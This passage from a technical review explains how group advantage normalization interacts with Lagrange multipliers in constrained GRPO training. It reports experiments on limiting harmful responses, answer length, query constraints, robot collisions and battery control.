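In the earlier problem with a detailed and a cautious answer, the two answers balanced at $\lambda = 0.5$ without normalization. The detailed answer has both the higher reward and the higher cost, so $Z_r$ and $Z_c$ are equal in every mixed group, and the advantage is $(1-\lambda)Z_r$. Normalization therefore moves the balance point to $\lambda = 1$. Doubling all the rewards would double the unnormalized balance point but leave the normalized one at 1. For a single prompt, we can recover the unnormalized value by multiplying $\lambda$ by $\sigma_r/\sigma_c$,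 which is one half here.

With several prompts, the policy may also earn less reward than the limit allows. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and breaking a rule earns 1 extra point on the first and 4 on the second. The limit allows violations in half of all responses. The best policy breaks the rule only on the second prompt, for an average gain of 2 points. Separate normalization removes the difference between 1 and 4, so both prompts get the same advantages. If the policy starts with equal violation rates, it ends up breaking the rule half the time on each prompt and gains an average of only 1.25 points. Sum-first normalization and Dr. GRPO preserve the difference, so with a multiplier between 1 and 4, they discourage violations on the first prompt and encourage them on the second.

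This loss of reward is inferred from the formulas, not shown by experiment, but *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that its update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

### A test with four kinds of advantage

Han compared the alternatives directly in November 2026, training a 2-billion-parameter model to decline harmful requests that combine images and text. A second model, the scorer, estimated the probability $p$ that a response gave harmful help. The reward on a harmful prompt was $1-p$, and the multiplier penalized $p$ again:

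$$r = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p.$$

Standardizing $r$ within the group cancels the factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier has no effect on these prompts. In the sum-first runs, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while estimated harm stayed at 15 to 21 percent, above the 10 percent limit. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 1,037 test prompts, averaged over three seeds, after correcting the scorer as described below.

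| Advantage | No limit | 10 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-first normalization | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Separate normalization | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| No division | 13.1% | 6.1% |

This confirms that sum-first normalization can disable a multiplier. Separate normalization fixes the problem, but so does leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Without the division, the limit reduced harm by 7.0 points, compared with 4.1 under separate normalization. Separate normalization ended with less harm partly because it started with less, and it moved the model about twice as far from its reference. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch made the limit nearly useless. In one seed, harm was 8.3 percent without the limit and 7.5 percent with it.

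The scorer needed correcting because a multiplier depends on the scorer's average score as well as its ranking of responses. A second limit allowed the model to refuse at most 10 percent of harmless requests. The scorer put the refusal rate at 18 percent when the labelled rate was 2 percent, so the multiplier for this limit rose and discouraged the model from refusing anything. With separate normalization and the uncorrected scores, harm fell only to 7.6 percent. Han then used a few hundred labelled responses to fit a curve that maps scores to observed rates while preserving the order of the scores. Han used the corrected scores in the penalties and the multiplier updates, but kept the original scores in the reward, where fine differences between responses matter.

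One of Han's experiments, which used a different scorer and no division, is also relevant to why Safe RLHF did better than fixed weights. A run with an adaptive multiplier ended with 7.6 percent harmful responses. Fixing the weight at 2, near the multiplier's peak, gave 8.1 percent, and fixing it at the multiplier's final value, 1.42, gave 12.0 percent, about the same as without a limit. How the multiplier changed during training seems to have mattered, at least over 80 training steps. However, each fixed-weight result comes from one seed, and the improvement with the adaptive multiplier ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 points over three seeds.

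### Other results with learned multipliers

Adding the reward and the cost before normalizing can still work for language models. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a multiplier to limit the average length of answers to mathematics questions, subtracting the length cost from the reward and then standardizing the total. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average length fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 51.1 to 50.3 percent. The multiplier accounts for only part of the reduction, because GRPO without the length cost also shortened responses, to 3,484 tokens. It probably did so because training cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens.

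The design of the cost may explain why sum-first normalization did little harm here. The cost is zero for any response within the length limit, so small differences among short answers can't dominate a group. The multiplier is also capped so that a correct long answer always scores above a wrong short one. Amplification in groups of correct but overlong answers then helps training by shortening the answers.

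*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) had already combined GRPO with multipliers to train models that turn questions into database queries. Its algorithm adds the weighted constraints to the reward, then applies GRPO to the sum. The constraints were five yes-or-no requirements, each of which had to hold at least 95 percent of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.0 percent of questions correctly on the development set of Spider, a standard benchmark, compared with 79.3 percent for a rerun of a method with hand-designed rewards. This is another case in which adding before normalizing did not prevent good results, though the comparison doesn't test the order of normalization.

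*SafeDojo* (2026) adopted Constrained GRPO's separate normalization to train a robot arm to avoid collisions. On one task, the adaptive multiplier raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 46 to 48 percent, but lowered overall success from 68 to 60 percent. The multiplier's starting value had a far larger effect. Collision-free success was 38 percent when it started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. At the final average cost of 0.101, against a limit of 0.2, each update would change the multiplier by about 0.005, so in the shorter runs it must have behaved much like a fixed weight.

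### Adaptive normalization for a control problem

In August 2026, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, proposed a method that uses the constraint both before and after normalization. Their task was to control a hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps so that its battery ended between 54.8 and 55.2 percent charged. The method, A-GRPO, first subtracts a penalty weighted by a multiplier. For each step $t$ of attempt $i$, it then adds up the remaining rewards, $G_{t,i}$, and compares them with those of the other attempts at the same step:

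$$\hat A_{t,i} = \frac{G_{t,i} - \mu_t}{\max(\sigma_t, \varphi_t)}, \qquad \varphi_t = a\,\overline{|G_t|} + \nu.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation at that step, $\overline{|G_t|}$ is the average absolute value of the totals, and $a$ and $\nu$ are small constants. Using one standard deviation for all steps would shrink the advantages near the end, where the totals contain fewer rewards and vary less. The floor $\varphi_t$ limits how much normalization amplifies tiny differences. For instance, with totals near −230 and $a = 0.01$, the floor is about 2.3, so a standard deviation of 0.1 produces typical advantages of 0.04 instead of 1. However, adding a constant to the reward changes the floor, because it changes the absolute values of the totals.

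After normalization, A-GRPO subtracts a further penalty that grows with each attempt's violation and adds a bonus for attempts that end within the allowed range. Normalization can't cancel the weights on these terms because they are applied after it. Rownak and colleagues prove that attempts within the range get higher advantages than violating ones if the weight on violations is large enough. In the experiments, that weight was capped at 0.10. With that cap, and where the normalized advantages have a standard deviation of 1, the proof would apply only if even the smallest violation exceeded 20 times the permitted deviation, so it explains little about these runs. Rownak and colleagues call the condition conservative and attribute part of the separation between the two kinds of attempts to the penalty.

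Over the last fifth of training, A-GRPO met the battery requirement in 75.4 percent of attempts, averaged over four seeds, compared with 27.4 percent for PPO with a multiplier. The target was 99 percent, so the weight on violations stayed at its cap and the multiplier stayed at or near its cap for most of training. In runs with one seed, a multiplier of 100 met the requirement 39.8 percent of the time, 350 met it 79.7 percent of the time, and 1,000 met it 49.2 percent of the time. Rownak and colleagues attribute the drop at 1,000 to noisier gradients. Since normalization keeps the advantages at the same overall size, a very large penalty would also crowd out the rest of the reward, as in the example with a multiplier of 100. Their sweeps varied the multiplier, the ranking weights and several training settings but not the normalization, so they don't show how much the floor or the step-by-step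 scaling contributed.
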